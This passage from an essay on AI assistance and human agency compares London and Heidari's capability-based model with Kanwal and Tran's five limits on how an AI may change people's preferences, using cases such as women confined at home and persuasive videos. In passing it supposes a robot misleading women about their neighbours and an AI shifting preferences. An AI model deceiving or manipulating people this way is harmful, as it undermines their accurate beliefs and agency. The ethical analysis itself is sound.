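Here b is the set of things a person does and is, x is her resources, s is the condition of her society, c is her own characteristics, and f is the way she uses what she has. To read books of her choice, an older woman needs a library and a way to get there (x and s), the ability to read (c), and neighbours who don't object to her going (s). Her freedom is the set of all the lives she could bring about by varying f and x.

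London and Heidari cite Sugden as a reason not to measure this whole set, but they use the set in two other ways. They first ask which of the lives open to her meet a minimum level on each of a list of basic capabilities, such as Nussbaum's. If at least one does, she has what they call real freedom. They hold that an AI must never remove the last such life from someone's options. This condition is deliberately weak. It allows her to give up some options for something she values, so the couple can have their child.

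London and Heidari then ask what the person being helped is trying to do with her life. They distinguish her considered values, which reflect a well-informed plan of life, from her everyday preferences. Everyday preferences are good enough for deciding whether to sign a form with a wooden or a mechanical pencil. In a serious decision, London and Heidari see following a preference that departs from her values as a breakdown of agency. They criticise an earlier definition of assistance for counting help with trivial goals that have nothing to do with a person's well-being. They also think that making up a shortfall in someone's capabilities isn't enough. The help must enable her to pursue projects of her own, or it may become unjustified paternalism.

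This account handles several of the earlier cases well. Ringtones count for little because they are not part of the basic minimum or, for most people, part of a plan of life. The novelist can stay at her desk, and London and Heidari accept that someone may knowingly choose a life below the minimum, such as by working far longer hours than she has to. On this account, the girl is also entitled to basic schooling, whatever the villagers want.

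Relying on a person's plan of life can bring back the problem of adaptive preferences. Suppose a woman has enough food, schooling and safety, but has grown up believing that women don't become judges. Her considered plan would not include becoming one, and an assistant that followed London and Heidari's account would help her with that plan. Their requirement that the plan be well informed would help if she had the facts wrong, but not if she knew them and still thought the job was for men.

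London and Heidari say that people's best available plans will usually meet the basic minimum, at least for adults who don't live in poverty or under severe oppression. That excludes the people Sen and Nussbaum worried about. If someone has no life above the minimum open to her, the condition against taking such a life away doesn't apply, and an AI must at least avoid making her position worse. She is still entitled to the minimum, but somebody else may have to provide it.

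Someone also has to choose the list of basic capabilities and set the minimum levels. Heitzig and Potham doubt that such a list is easy to compile, and think an AI would need a deep understanding of what things mean to people to use it. London and Heidari are also somewhat cautious. They wrote the model to give AI developers and ethicists a common vocabulary, and say they do not currently intend anyone to automate it. They have not tested it with an AI system and its users.

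### Limits on how an AI changes what people want

Kanwal and Tran would still have an AI try to improve people's well-being, estimated partly from their preferences, but they would allow only policies that respect five limits.

1. The AI does not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, her goals and her deeper values.
2. Looking back at the end, she does not regret too much of what happened.
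3. The AI does not change her preferences too far or too fast, compared with some baseline.
4. The AI does not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
5. The AI keeps her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

The fourth limit would forbid the robot from misleading the women about whether their neighbours were going to work. The third would make it harder for an assistant to unsettle the novelist or the man who has stopped drinking. Measuring a person's options would do neither directly.

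The other limits deal less well with adaptation. A woman whose wants, goals and values have all adapted to staying at home has little inner conflict. The programme near Mahabubnagar may well have created some when it led women to see their conditions as bad. An assistant that avoided causing such conflict might not mention the clinic. Checking for regret at the end doesn't help either, because a woman persuaded by the ruler's videos would have none.

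The limit on changing preferences applies equally in both directions. Suppose videos raise the share of mornings on which a woman wants to be at home from 25% to 97%, and another programme later brings it back to 25%. Both changes are 72 percentage points, so a limit that stopped the videos would also stop the second programme. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that when a person's existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination, comparing her with how she would have developed without the AI is not enough, and intervention may be necessary to preserve her agency.

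They also suggest that the baseline can differ with the setting. In education, for example, it might be the effect a human tutor would have had. Their paper is a mathematical sketch that has not been tested on people, and it leaves open how to measure preferences, how much change to allow and which baseline to use. Of these, the baseline matters most for the woman at home. If designers compare her with how she would be after ten more years behind locked doors, a new interest in school will look like the AI's influence. If they instead compare her with how she would be had the doors always been open, her wish to stay at home may look like the effect of the locks.
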